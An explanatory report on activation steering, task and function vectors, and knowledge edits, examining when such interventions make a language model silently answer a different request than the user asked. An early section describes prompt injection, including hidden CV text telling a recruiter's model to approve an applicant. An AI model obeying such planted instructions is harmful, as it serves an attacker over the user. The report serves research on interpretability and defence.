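# When steering a model silently changes its understanding of the user's request

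## What does it mean for a model to answer a different question?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining the model or changing the user's prompt. Developers use it to make models more truthful, to make them refuse dangerous requests, and to stop them from agreeing with whatever a user says. Sometimes steering also alters the information inside the model about what the user asked for. The model then answers the altered request instead of the original one, often quite competently. Editing a model's stored knowledge can have the same effect, as can instructions that an attacker hides in a web page.

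Suppose a user gives a model a short program containing a function f, which multiplies its two inputs, and asks for f(3, 4). The right answer is 12, but an engineer has altered the model's internals, and it answers 7. The model may have added the numbers, but an intervention can also produce a 7 without any addition. This example is invented, but researchers have run an experiment much like it.

### Inside the model

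A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far, and generates a reply one token at a time.

The model starts with an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents that token. The list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer has two parts, attention and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from one token's position to another's, so the numbers at the end of the user's question can depend on the multiplication sign several lines earlier. The MLP then transforms the numbers at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations.

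The usual picture of how the layers fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Neither part of a layer overwrites what it receives. Each computes something and adds it on:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running total h is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer takes input from it and adds output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. For each token, h contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and can contain tens of thousands in a large one.

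Since h is a sum, anyone with access to the running model can add another term to it. The later layers receive only the total, with nothing to mark which part came from the model's own layers and which part was added.

### Adding a vector

Basic steering consists of exactly that extra term:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a list of numbers with as many entries as h, and α sets how strongly to apply it. The standard recipe for v is a difference of means, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in its survey of the field. The engineer runs the model on two sets of prompts, records the activations at one layer, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

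In the invented case, one set might contain functions that add and the other functions that multiply. Suppose h has only two numbers. If the adding prompts average (1, 4) and the multiplying prompts average (3, 1), then v is (−2, 3). The user's prompt, which contains a multiplying function, produces an h of (3.5, 1). With α at 1, the steered value is (1.5, 4), close to the average for addition. With α at 10, it is (−16.5, 31), far from anything the model produces on its own.

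An early version of steering needed only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model continued other text. They built a wedding vector in a similar way and tested it on GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards. At the best layer, the vector raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The wider family of methods is called representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys it, drawing on more than 130 papers.

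*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) states the assumption behind all of this, which is that adding a vector that represents a concept moves the model's internal state towards that concept. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because a difference of means contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of prompts. If the adding functions also tended to be shorter, or to return smaller numbers, v contains some of that too. The engineer's label for v describes the prompts used to compute it, and may not describe what the later layers do with it.

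In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention method fixed and varied only the text and token positions from which they collected activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting a behaviour, before any reply was written, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished replies that displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works more through representations of what the model is about to do than through traces of what the text already contains. If they are right, a useful steering vector is close to the model's information about its current task, so it would not be surprising if adding one sometimes changed which task the model performs.

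### Knowledge edits and prompt injection

A knowledge edit changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to replace one stored fact with another, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Barez and colleagues point out that steering acts only while the model runs, whereas an edit is permanent and so is present for every later prompt, including those unrelated to the company.

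In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model was only meant to process, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't directly change the model's activations or weights. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one run of tokens, with no built-in boundary between instruction and data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that when the model can also browse and use tools, the planted text can direct its actions as well as bias its answers.

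Prompt injection changes a model's activations only through the text the model processes, so someone who reads the whole input can find the cause. Steering and knowledge edits leave no trace in the input.

### Changed reading, pushed answer, breakdown

The answer 7 could come from a changed reading, in which the intervention altered the model's information about the function to "add" and the later layers then added 3 to 4 in the normal way. It could also be a pushed answer, in which the intervention only made the token "7" more probable while the model's information about the request still specified "multiply".

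Suppose a steered model is asked to multiply 3 and 4 and answers 7. Steering may have made it read the request as addition, or may only have pushed it towards the answer "7". Asking it to multiply 5 and 6 distinguishes the two cases. If the model is adding, it answers 11. A push towards "7" would not produce that answer, because the model would still say 7 if the push were strong and might go back to 30 if it were weak.

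Steering can also cause breakdown, where the intervention is so strong that the model no longer processes any request coherently. The α of 10 in the toy calculation risks this. To exclude such cases, Ye and colleagues counted a steered reply as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and stayed readable, without collapsing into flooding, repetition or malformed text.

| Inputs to f | Correct answer | Changed reading ("add") | Pushed answer ("7") | Breakdown |
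|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 7 | 7 | unreadable |
| 5 and 6 | 30 | 11 | 7 | unreadable |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | unreadable |

In the last row, a model with a changed reading still answers correctly, because two plus two equals two times two. Neither a correct answer nor a wrong one is enough to show whether the model's reading has changed.

Real cases are rarely this clear. When Turner and colleagues added their "Love" vector to the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". That is a sensible continuation of "I love you because", so the vector may have changed how the model read the prompt. But we would expect the same continuation if the vector had only made affectionate words more likely, so this one example can't show which happened. An intervention can also do some of both. Barez and colleagues warn that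 a single vector may affect several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour in an unintended way, so they treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) gives the strictest criterion for a changed reading. Under this criterion, an edit changes the state a model computes from only when some later computation uses the edited value in the way that state's meaning requires. Replacing 3 and 4 with 5 and 6 is a crude test of the same idea. If the model represents "add" and is using it, it should produce the new sum.

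### What counts as the reading

A model's reading of a request is the information about what is being asked that its later computation actually uses. Much of the information in a model goes unused. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age whether or not any system uses it. Likewise, a statistical link between an activation and some property of the input is not enough to make the activation a representation of that property. In the steered model, traces of "multiply" may well survive in the residual stream, since what one layer adds persists until another removes it. An engineer who found those traces might conclude that the model had understood the request correctly, even though every later layer was working from "add".

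Philosophers have proposed similar conditions for language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a set from Harding (2023), including that the system must use the information to perform the task and that the activation must be capable of misrepresenting. The paper disagrees with the second condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute. We can tell that a changed reading is wrong by comparing it with the prompt, without a theory of how internal states come to have a correct meaning.

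A model can have a changed reading without being conscious or understanding anything as a person does. Even a pocket calculator has a changed reading if its maker has wired the × key to the addition circuit, while a calculator with its display stuck at 7 gives a pushed answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) go further in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that internal features which play the right causal role amount to a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

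An intervention can alter one part of a request and leave the others alone. In the example so far, it changed the operation from "multiply" to "add". It could instead change the subject. If the program also contains a function g that subtracts, a model that takes the question to be about g answers −1. It could change the relation, meaning what the user wants to know about the subject. A model that takes the question to be how many inputs f has, instead of what value f returns, answers 2. It could change the speaker, as when a comment in the program says to reply only "OK" and the model treats the comment as coming from the user. It could also change the situation, so that the model mistakes a working engineer's query for a classroom exercise and replies with a hint.

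A well-known demonstration shows how hard it can be to tell which part of the question has changed. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when asked about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. The relation seems to have survived, since the reply still describes a physical form. The subject seems to have changed from the model to the bridge, although a strong push towards bridge-related words could produce much the same text. The reply does show that the model had not broken down, even at that strength.

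### The right answer to the wrong request

In the troublesome case, the model carries out an altered request faithfully and the change is silent. The model is faithful when its answer is correct for the altered request, as when it gives 7 for the sum of 3 and 4. The change is silent when the output is fluent, the user's prompt is the same as before, and no warning appears. Prompt injection is only partly silent, because it leaves the user's own message alone but changes the text that reaches the model, and that change would be visible in a log of the full input.

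A model can follow an altered request faithfully without doing what the user asked. Instruction fidelity is how far the output carries out the request as the user originally wrote it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) applies the same rule to prompt injection, where the original task still determines whether a response is correct, and an injected instruction neither redefines the user's request nor authorises extra actions. By that measure, the answer 7 fails completely, even if the addition behind it is correct.

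Fidelity comes in degrees. If the user had asked for the number alone, "The function returns 12, because it multiplies its inputs" would satisfy most of the request but miss one condition. Fidelity is also a property of the output, so it can't be used to determine what happened inside the model. A changed reading, a pushed answer and a breakdown all score zero when the inputs are 3 and 4, and the changed reading gets full marks when they are 2 and 2. Developers sometimes want low fidelity, as when they steer a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

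For the user, the three outcomes differ mainly in how easy they are to notice. Breakdown is obvious. A pushed answer usually becomes noticeable after a few questions, because 7 keeps appearing where it makes no sense. A changed reading is harder to notice because the answers are all consistent with addition: 7 for 3 and 4, 11 for 5 and 6, 4 for 2 and 2. To discover that the model should have multiplied, the user has to go back to the program and work out the answers.

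## Can an edit to a model's activations replace the task or input it works from?

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic experiment on a real model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that closely resembles the invented multiplication example. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations halfway through Claude as a sum of directions. It typically used fewer than 300 directions per token, from a pool of a million or more. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the text that activates it.

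Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude that was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responded to a function called "bar" when the code defined bar as addition, but not when bar was defined as multiplication. It also responded when bar only called a second function that did the adding. The researchers then forced the feature on while Claude processed code with no addition in it. By their account, this "tricked" the model into believing that it had been asked to run an addition.

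A second feature responded to mistakes in code, such as a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, or a division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. With the feature forced on, Claude reported an error in a program that had none and invented an error message. With the feature forced to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug. When the prompt also ended with ">>>", which marks where a Python user types a new line, Claude rewrote the code correctly, though this effect depended on the details of the prompt.

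The invented error message could be a pushed answer, since a feature for code errors might just make error messages more likely. The negative case is a little harder to explain that way, because the model had to work out what the repaired program would print. But that output might already have been the next most likely text, so an edit that only made error messages less likely could also have produced it. Templeton and colleagues show individual examples and no success rates, so we don't know whether the "tricked" model would have added other numbers correctly.

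### One vector for a whole task

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a capable model answers "late", though the prompt never mentions opposites. To do this, the model has to represent the task somewhere between the examples and the answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for that representation in the attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer.

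They first ran a model on many prompts with correct examples of one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", which made the model much less accurate. Into these spoiled prompts they inserted one head's average output at a time and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads that helped most across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

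v(task) = average output of head 1 + … + average output of head 10

Todd and colleagues added v to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested this on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and English-to-French translation, and counted only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

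The same antonym vector has to yield "late", "cold" and "short" for different words, so it can't contain the answer, and the model must be using the word in the prompt to find each opposite. The vector can also override a request for a synonym. When the prompt read "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

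The vector might instead push towards a whole class of words, such as plural nouns, leaving the model to pick whichever one best fits the input. Todd and colleagues tested a version of this. For each function vector, they built a new vector that favours the same top 100 words. For antonyms, the substitute worked 4.8% of the time, against 48.2% for the original. For capital cities, it worked 58.1% of the time, against 83.2%, so a push towards the names of capitals may account for much of the effect on that task. Function vectors also lose most of their effect in the late layers, where a simple push towards certain words ought to work well.

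Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item in a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector should make a model give the capital of the last country, so "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" should produce "Paris". GPT-J got 60% of such lists right with the vector, compared with 32% when it had ten worked examples and no vector. The same arithmetic for "opposite of the last word" worked only 7% of the time.

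### When the examples and the vector disagree

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tests whether copied activations can replace the examples in a prompt. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The first run contains examples of a task and a dummy question, and the second contains only the real question. At a middle layer, the last token's residual stream from the first run overwrites that of the second. Hendel and colleagues call the copied activations a task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the second run kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the model has with the examples in its prompt. Without the task vector, it reached only 10–20%.

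For the conflict, they left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another.

| Task shown in the prompt | Task carried by the vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Convert to upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

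In the second row, the prompt contains examples such as "a, b, c → c", but the model mostly follows the vector and answers with the first item. The layers after the edit could still have used those examples through attention, so it seems that by this depth the model relies on its summary of the task and seldom uses the examples themselves.

These were simple tasks with one-token answers, and later work has found limits to the method. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the particular question. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, and notes that the way task vectors work is still poorly understood.

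*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method on newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. A simple classifier could identify the prompt's task from the activations at almost any token, but vectors from most of those tokens had no useful effect in another prompt. The ones that worked came mainly from the colon just before the answer. An engineer might therefore edit a token where a classifier can identify the task and still change nothing. On two tasks, counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, even the best vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model had with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks require the model to track a running state, which a single vector may not capture.

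### Swapping the question

Most users ask for what they want in words instead of giving examples. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied prompts that pair a context, such as a short story, with a question about it. Suppose one prompt has a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while a second has a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. They copied the last token's residual stream at a middle layer from the first run into the second.

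The model answers "Paris", which is the first prompt's question applied to the second prompt's story. It would have answered "Bob" if it had still been answering the second prompt's question, or "Valencia" if the edit had carried over the first prompt's answer. Variengien and Winsor designed their tasks so that every question about a given story has a different answer, so the model's answer always shows which question it answered.

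They tested 18 open models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of tasks, including translation, code and stories. To check that the middle layers handle the question and the later ones look up the answer, they used this copying to separate the two stages. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept at least 70% of its original probability. They also tried the copying as a defence against distracting text in prompts. Overwriting the model's representation of the question with one from a single trusted prompt raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on such prompts from 15.5% to 97.5%.

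An edit can also replace an intermediate conclusion while leaving the question unchanged. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features for Texas that were active between the city and the answer, although the prompt never mentions Texas. They suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they instead suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals, so the state and the request for a capital seem to be separate inputs to the answer.

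Other experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* changed the operation, from antonym to synonym, or the word it applied to, from "small" to "hot". The synonym swap required setting the synonym features to six times their activation in a prompt that asks for a synonym, so it is weaker evidence of what happens at natural strengths. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

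### Editing a state the model keeps track of

In all of these experiments, researchers knew roughly how changing the task should change the answer, but they had no exact rule for what the model should compute next. Shih and colleagues built a task that has such a rule. A model starts in one of eight states, applies a list of moves and writes down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part that depends only on which moves have been made, and a hidden bit that also depends on their order.

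They used two sets of rules, both from group theory: the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8. A step in Q8 is short enough to work by hand. We can write the eight states as 1, i, j and k and their negatives, with the letter as the visible part and the sign as the hidden bit. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j, using these rules:

ij = k, jk = i, ki = j

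ji = −k, kj = −i, ik = −j

i² = j² = k² = −1

Starting from 1, the moves i and then j lead to ji, which is −k. The same moves in the other order lead to ij, which is k. The results differ only in sign, so a model that just counts moves can't get the sign right.

Now let the moves be i, j, i. The correct trace is i, then −k, then i × (−k) = j. Suppose the model has reached the second state, and the text reads −k. Shih and colleagues change the activations at that token to encode k instead, and leave the text unchanged. If the later layers compute from the edited state, the next state should be i × k = −j.

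Their edit is a careful version of the difference of means:

h′ = h + P(mean activation in the edited state − mean activation in the original state)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the 16 directions, out of 3,584 dimensions, that best separate the two values of the hidden bit. The edit was made at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model that had been fine-tuned to write out its states. The next hidden bit matched the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With the same kind of edit in random directions, or in directions outside those 16, it matched about 2% of the time.

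A push towards a minus sign could also produce −j, so Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move.

| State the model computes from | Next move is i | Next move is j |
|---|---|---|
| −k, as printed | j | −i |
| k, as edited | −j | i |

In the bottom row, the correct sign for the edited state is minus after one move and plus after the other, so an edit that just pushed the model towards "minus" would be right for only one of the moves. The model gave the sign that fitted the actual move more often than the sign that fitted the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8. The gap would have been zero if the move had made no difference.

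Another worry is that activations taken from a trace that really passed through k might carry that trace's next answer along with the state, because the prompt lists all the moves before the trace begins. Shih and colleagues tested this by inserting activations from a real occurrence of the edited state whose next step had the opposite sign. For example, the source might go from k to i under the move j, while the prompt under test calls for the move i, which gives −j. The model followed the move in the prompt under test on 80% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8.

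An edit that let the model finish its original calculation and then reversed the result would also pass these tests, because flipping the sign of a state always flips the sign of the next one. But changing −k to k and changing k to −k take opposite vectors, and it is hard to see how both could act as the same signal to reverse the answer. The path of the effect through the model is also consistent with the model looking up the edited state. In Q8, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect. In D8, the effect was spread across more connections, and cutting four removed about 69% of it.

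The result holds in a second family of models. Mistral-7B, with the same fine-tuning, followed the edited state 93% of the time in Q8 and 94% in D8, and its gaps on the other two tests were between 0.84 and 0.89. This is the best evidence so far that an edit can replace what a model computes from, because the model applies the right rule to the edited value and its answer changes with the move as it should.

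The evidence also comes from models that Shih and colleagues trained for an artificial task, on sequences of at most six moves. The original Qwen and Mistral models stayed at chance on the same test, as did versions trained on the same moves to give only the final state. The activations contained the printed bit in every version, but only the models trained to write out each state computed the next state from it. When Qwen wrote its own trace instead of continuing a correct one supplied by the researchers, agreement in Q8 fell to 66%, below the 70% pass mark they had set in advance. Agreement in D8 was 90%. Both figures cover only runs in which the model's trace was correct up to the edit (46% of runs in Q8 and 77% in D8).

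Replacing the state leaves the user's instructions intact, so the model still applies the moves on the list, but it applies them to the wrong state. In the runs where Qwen wrote its own trace, the final answer followed the edited state 72% of the time in Q8 and 85% in D8. Someone checking the worked example would find −k followed by −j, which looks like an ordinary multiplication slip, and every step after it could be correct. Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors and found that they didn't replace a state in a comparable way, even where they changed the answer.

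### Moving part of the way, and changing one relation

A change of task can also be partial. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences from a few possible sources. In one version, each sequence is a series of rolls from one of three loaded dice, and the model has to predict the next roll without being told which die it is. They found that the model's activations are close to a sum of this form:

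h ≈ average + w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + a part for the latest token

Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors for the three dice, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The possible mixtures form a triangle (a simplex) with one die at each corner. As the rolls accumulate, the activations move from the middle of the triangle towards a corner. The weights stay close to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to each die.

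Yan and colleagues then chose the mixture weights themselves, at random. If the first die lands on six half the time and the second a tenth of the time, a model edited to weight them equally should give six a probability of 0.3. They measured how far the model's predictions were from the mixture's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The edit reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for sequences in which each token depends on the one before. When they assigned the tasks to the wrong corners, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20, so the edit had to target the right tasks as well as the right part of the activations.

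If larger models work the same way, a weak edit could leave a model hedging between the user's task and another one, though this is a guess. Yan and colleagues found a similar triangle in Llama-3.1-8B, where the weight on one persona rose from a third to 0.95 after 128 statements from that persona. They only observed the weights and didn't try to set them. The triangle also covers a limited set of tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the small models used directions almost at right angles to it, so an edit inside the triangle would probably miss them.

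The last experiment changes which fact about a subject the model looks up. It uses a masked diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so each word's position can take in information from later words. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) found that the first attention layer of such a model carries the wording of the requested relation, such as "director", into the position of the subject, such as a film's name. In an ordinary language model, the position of the film's name can't take in a later word, and the model selects the relation at the end of the prompt.

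Guo and colleagues made four cards for each film, one each for its director, composer, screenwriter and producer. They recorded Dream-7B's activations at the film's name in a question and looked for the card with the most similar activations. When they removed what the relation words had contributed, accuracy in choosing among a film's four cards dropped to chance, but the activations still matched the right film every time. They then replaced that contribution with one from a question that asked for a different relation about the same film. The share of questions that matched the wrong relation's card rose from 15% to 56%.

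This shows that an edit can redirect what the early activations match. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether Dream's own answers changed with it.

In questions about two films, swapping the two contributions raised wrong-relation matches by 24 points when each relation stood next to its film, as in "for A, identify the director; for B, identify the producer". The same swap lowered them by 5 points in crossed questions, which ask for "the director for the former and the producer for the latter". The unedited activations for these questions favoured the wrong relation by 48% to 43%, so the model hadn't yet matched each relation to its film. The swapped-in contribution came from a question with the two relations reversed, where the activations probably also favoured the wrong relation, which was the right one for the original question.

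## How can a changed reading be told apart from a pushed answer?

The group-theory task used by Shih and colleagues has an exact rule for every next step, which let them show that an edit had replaced a state. Most steering is done on tasks without such a rule. An engineer who adds a vector for honesty, or for translating into Spanish, usually only checks whether the replies are more honest or more often in Spanish. A changed reading and a pushed answer would both pass that check.

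To tell a changed reading from a pushed answer, the engineer can keep the intervention the same and change something else that the right answer depends on. In the multiplication example, this meant asking about 5 and 6 instead of 3 and 4. The engineer can also change what the possible replies mean, for instance by swapping the letters on a multiple-choice question or, when testing refusal, by inverting the reply that the prompt asks for. If the intervention changed the model's reading, its effect should follow the new meaning. If it only makes certain tokens more likely, it should still favour those tokens after their meaning changes.

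### Swapping the letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels a behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The prompt offered these labels as options A, B and C, in that order.

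Each steering vector was the difference between two mean activations, taken at the last token before the answer, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. Adding the vector from "taboo" to "expected" to a new prompt makes the model more likely to answer C. The vector may have changed the model's reading of the behaviour to "expected", or it may just favour the letter C.

Gao and colleagues kept the vector and gave the letters new meanings. In one version, A meant expected, B meant taboo and C meant normal. For the taboo-to-expected vector, they then compared two quantities:

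semantic-label effect = change in [log p(A) − log p(B)]

extraction-index effect = change in [log p(C) − log p(A)]

The semantic-label effect is positive if steering favours the letter that now means "expected" over the one that now means "taboo". The extraction-index effect uses the letters' meanings from when the vector was built, so it is positive if steering still favours C over A.

With the original letters, the two effects are identical and average 4.63. With the new letters, the extraction-index effect averaged 3.00 and the semantic-label effect averaged −0.33 across the four models and three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected), after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. These are natural logarithms, so an effect of 3.00 multiplies the odds of the old target letter by about 20, while −0.33 lowers the odds of the letter with the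 right meaning by about 28%. An engineer who wanted the model to answer "expected" would have pushed it towards C, which now meant "normal".

The extraction-index effect was also larger than the semantic-label effect for the other four ways of reassigning the letters. The semantic-label effect reached 2.18 in one of them, but A still meant "taboo" there. A vector that only made A less likely would therefore have moved the model away from "taboo" without changing how it judged the behaviour.

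The models probably didn't just ignore the new answer key, because without steering their accuracy averaged between 47% and 51% across the six keys, against 33% for guessing. Gao and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the 309 pairs of cases that a model got right under every key, and the old letters still had the advantage.

In the first test, C was always on the third line, so the vector might have pushed the model towards that line instead of the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore shuffled the lines and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect followed the label's place in the alphabet or number sequence more than its line on the page. A vector built with C as its target also pushed the model towards Z and 3, though much less, so the push isn't entirely tied to one token. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with A to C to 0.97 with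 X to Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen was the exception in this larger test, with a semantic-label effect of 2.20 and an extraction-index effect of 1.55.

Randomising whether the target answer is A or B while building the vector keeps a preference for either letter out of the average, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards each letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters for 40 datasets on traits such as openness and narcissism. Their vectors still worked better when the target answer was A on some datasets and when it was B on others. On several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended.

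### The part of the vector that matters

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the NormBank vectors that produced the preference for a letter. For each training prompt, they computed the gradient of the model's preference between two letters, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations alters that preference fastest. In each model, 4 to 16 directions out of several thousand accounted for more than 90% of these gradients' squared length.

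They split each steering vector into a part that lies along those directions and a part at right angles to them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. For instance, the vector (3, 7) has a squared length of 9 + 49 = 58, and its first number contributes 9 of that, or 15.5%.

The letter-sensitive part of the NormBank vectors made up 15.4% of their squared length on average, but used alone it kept 96.3% of the extraction-index effect. The remaining part, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0%, and scaling it up to the full vector's length made almost no difference. This remaining part also had very little effect on which meaning the model chose, so the letter preference wasn't masking a strong effect on the model's judgement. Gao and colleagues also built a vector of the same length from the letter gradients alone, and its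 extraction-index effect was nearly twice that of the steering vector.

The preference also depends on where the activations come from. When Gao and colleagues took them from the end of the scenario, before the model had processed the question or the options, the extraction-index effect fell by 98%, and the already small semantic-label effect fell too. This complicates the finding by Ye and colleagues that the last token of a prompt is an especially good source of steering vectors. They judged whole replies, so their result doesn't depend on letters. But an engineer who takes a vector from the last token of a multiple-choice prompt and tests it on questions with the same letters may be measuring little more than a preference for one letter.

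Multiple-choice results can also disagree with a model's open-ended replies. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice results towards the refusing option but didn't increase refusal in open-ended replies. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score for the sycophantic option but made open-ended replies more sycophantic, by about 1.1 points on a 10-point scale.

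### When the effect follows the meaning

Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that labels everyday actions bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. Gao and colleagues built vectors with A for bad, B for ok and C for good, then reassigned the letters in the same five ways. The semantic-label effect was positive every time and always larger than the extraction-index effect. When B meant good and C meant ok, for example, steering shifted the probabilities by 0.196 towards the right meaning and by 0.102 towards the old letter. (These are differences in probability, so they aren't comparable with the NormBank figures above.)

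Part of the difference may come from the layer where the vector is added. For Social Chemistry 101, Gao and colleagues added it near the middle of three of the four models. When they tried several depths on NormBank, with vectors of equal length, the effect at the halfway point also followed meaning slightly more than letters, and it followed letters more only in later layers. That would make sense if the middle layers compute the judgement and the later ones select a token to express it. But the two experiments also differed in their prompts, vector strength and how they paired examples, so depth may not fully explain the difference.

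The task in a third dataset, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Three of the models followed the old letters under every reassignment, and Qwen followed the meaning under every one. The method used to build a vector therefore doesn't determine its effect, so engineers have to test each combination of model and task.

A steering vector could make the model favour whichever option means "good" without changing its information about the action, so an answer that follows the options' meaning doesn't establish a changed reading. To rule that out, we would need to ask a further question whose answer depends on how the model judged the action, such as what a bystander should do next. If the steered model took an insult to be a kindness, its advice to the bystander should change to match.

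### Copying in the model's own activation

Another test is whether steering puts the model into a state that it also reaches on its own when it performs the task. Shih and colleagues applied this test to the function vectors of Todd and colleagues. If a function vector works by recreating the model's natural state at some layer, copying that state in directly should also work, and the vector should work at about the size of the natural change.

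As in the original work, each test item had two prompts that ended with the same new word. The correct prompt had ten worked examples of a task, such as English-to-Spanish translation, and the shuffled prompt had the answers mixed up. The aim was to make the model answer the shuffled prompt as if its examples were correct.

Shih and colleagues measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer to the same task. For a question about the past tense of "walk", the wrong answer might be "sang". A vector that favoured all past-tense verbs equally would not change this difference, so the score discounts that kind of pushed answer.

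For reference, they copied the last token's activations from the correct run into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and at every layer after it. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models. They expressed every other result as a share of that gain:

normalised effect = average gain from the intervention ÷ average gain from the reference

A score of 0 means no improvement on average, and 1 means as much improvement as the reference. The reference only provides a scale. Because it includes the last layer, where the activations contain the finished answer, its success is weak evidence of how the model represents the task.

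| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
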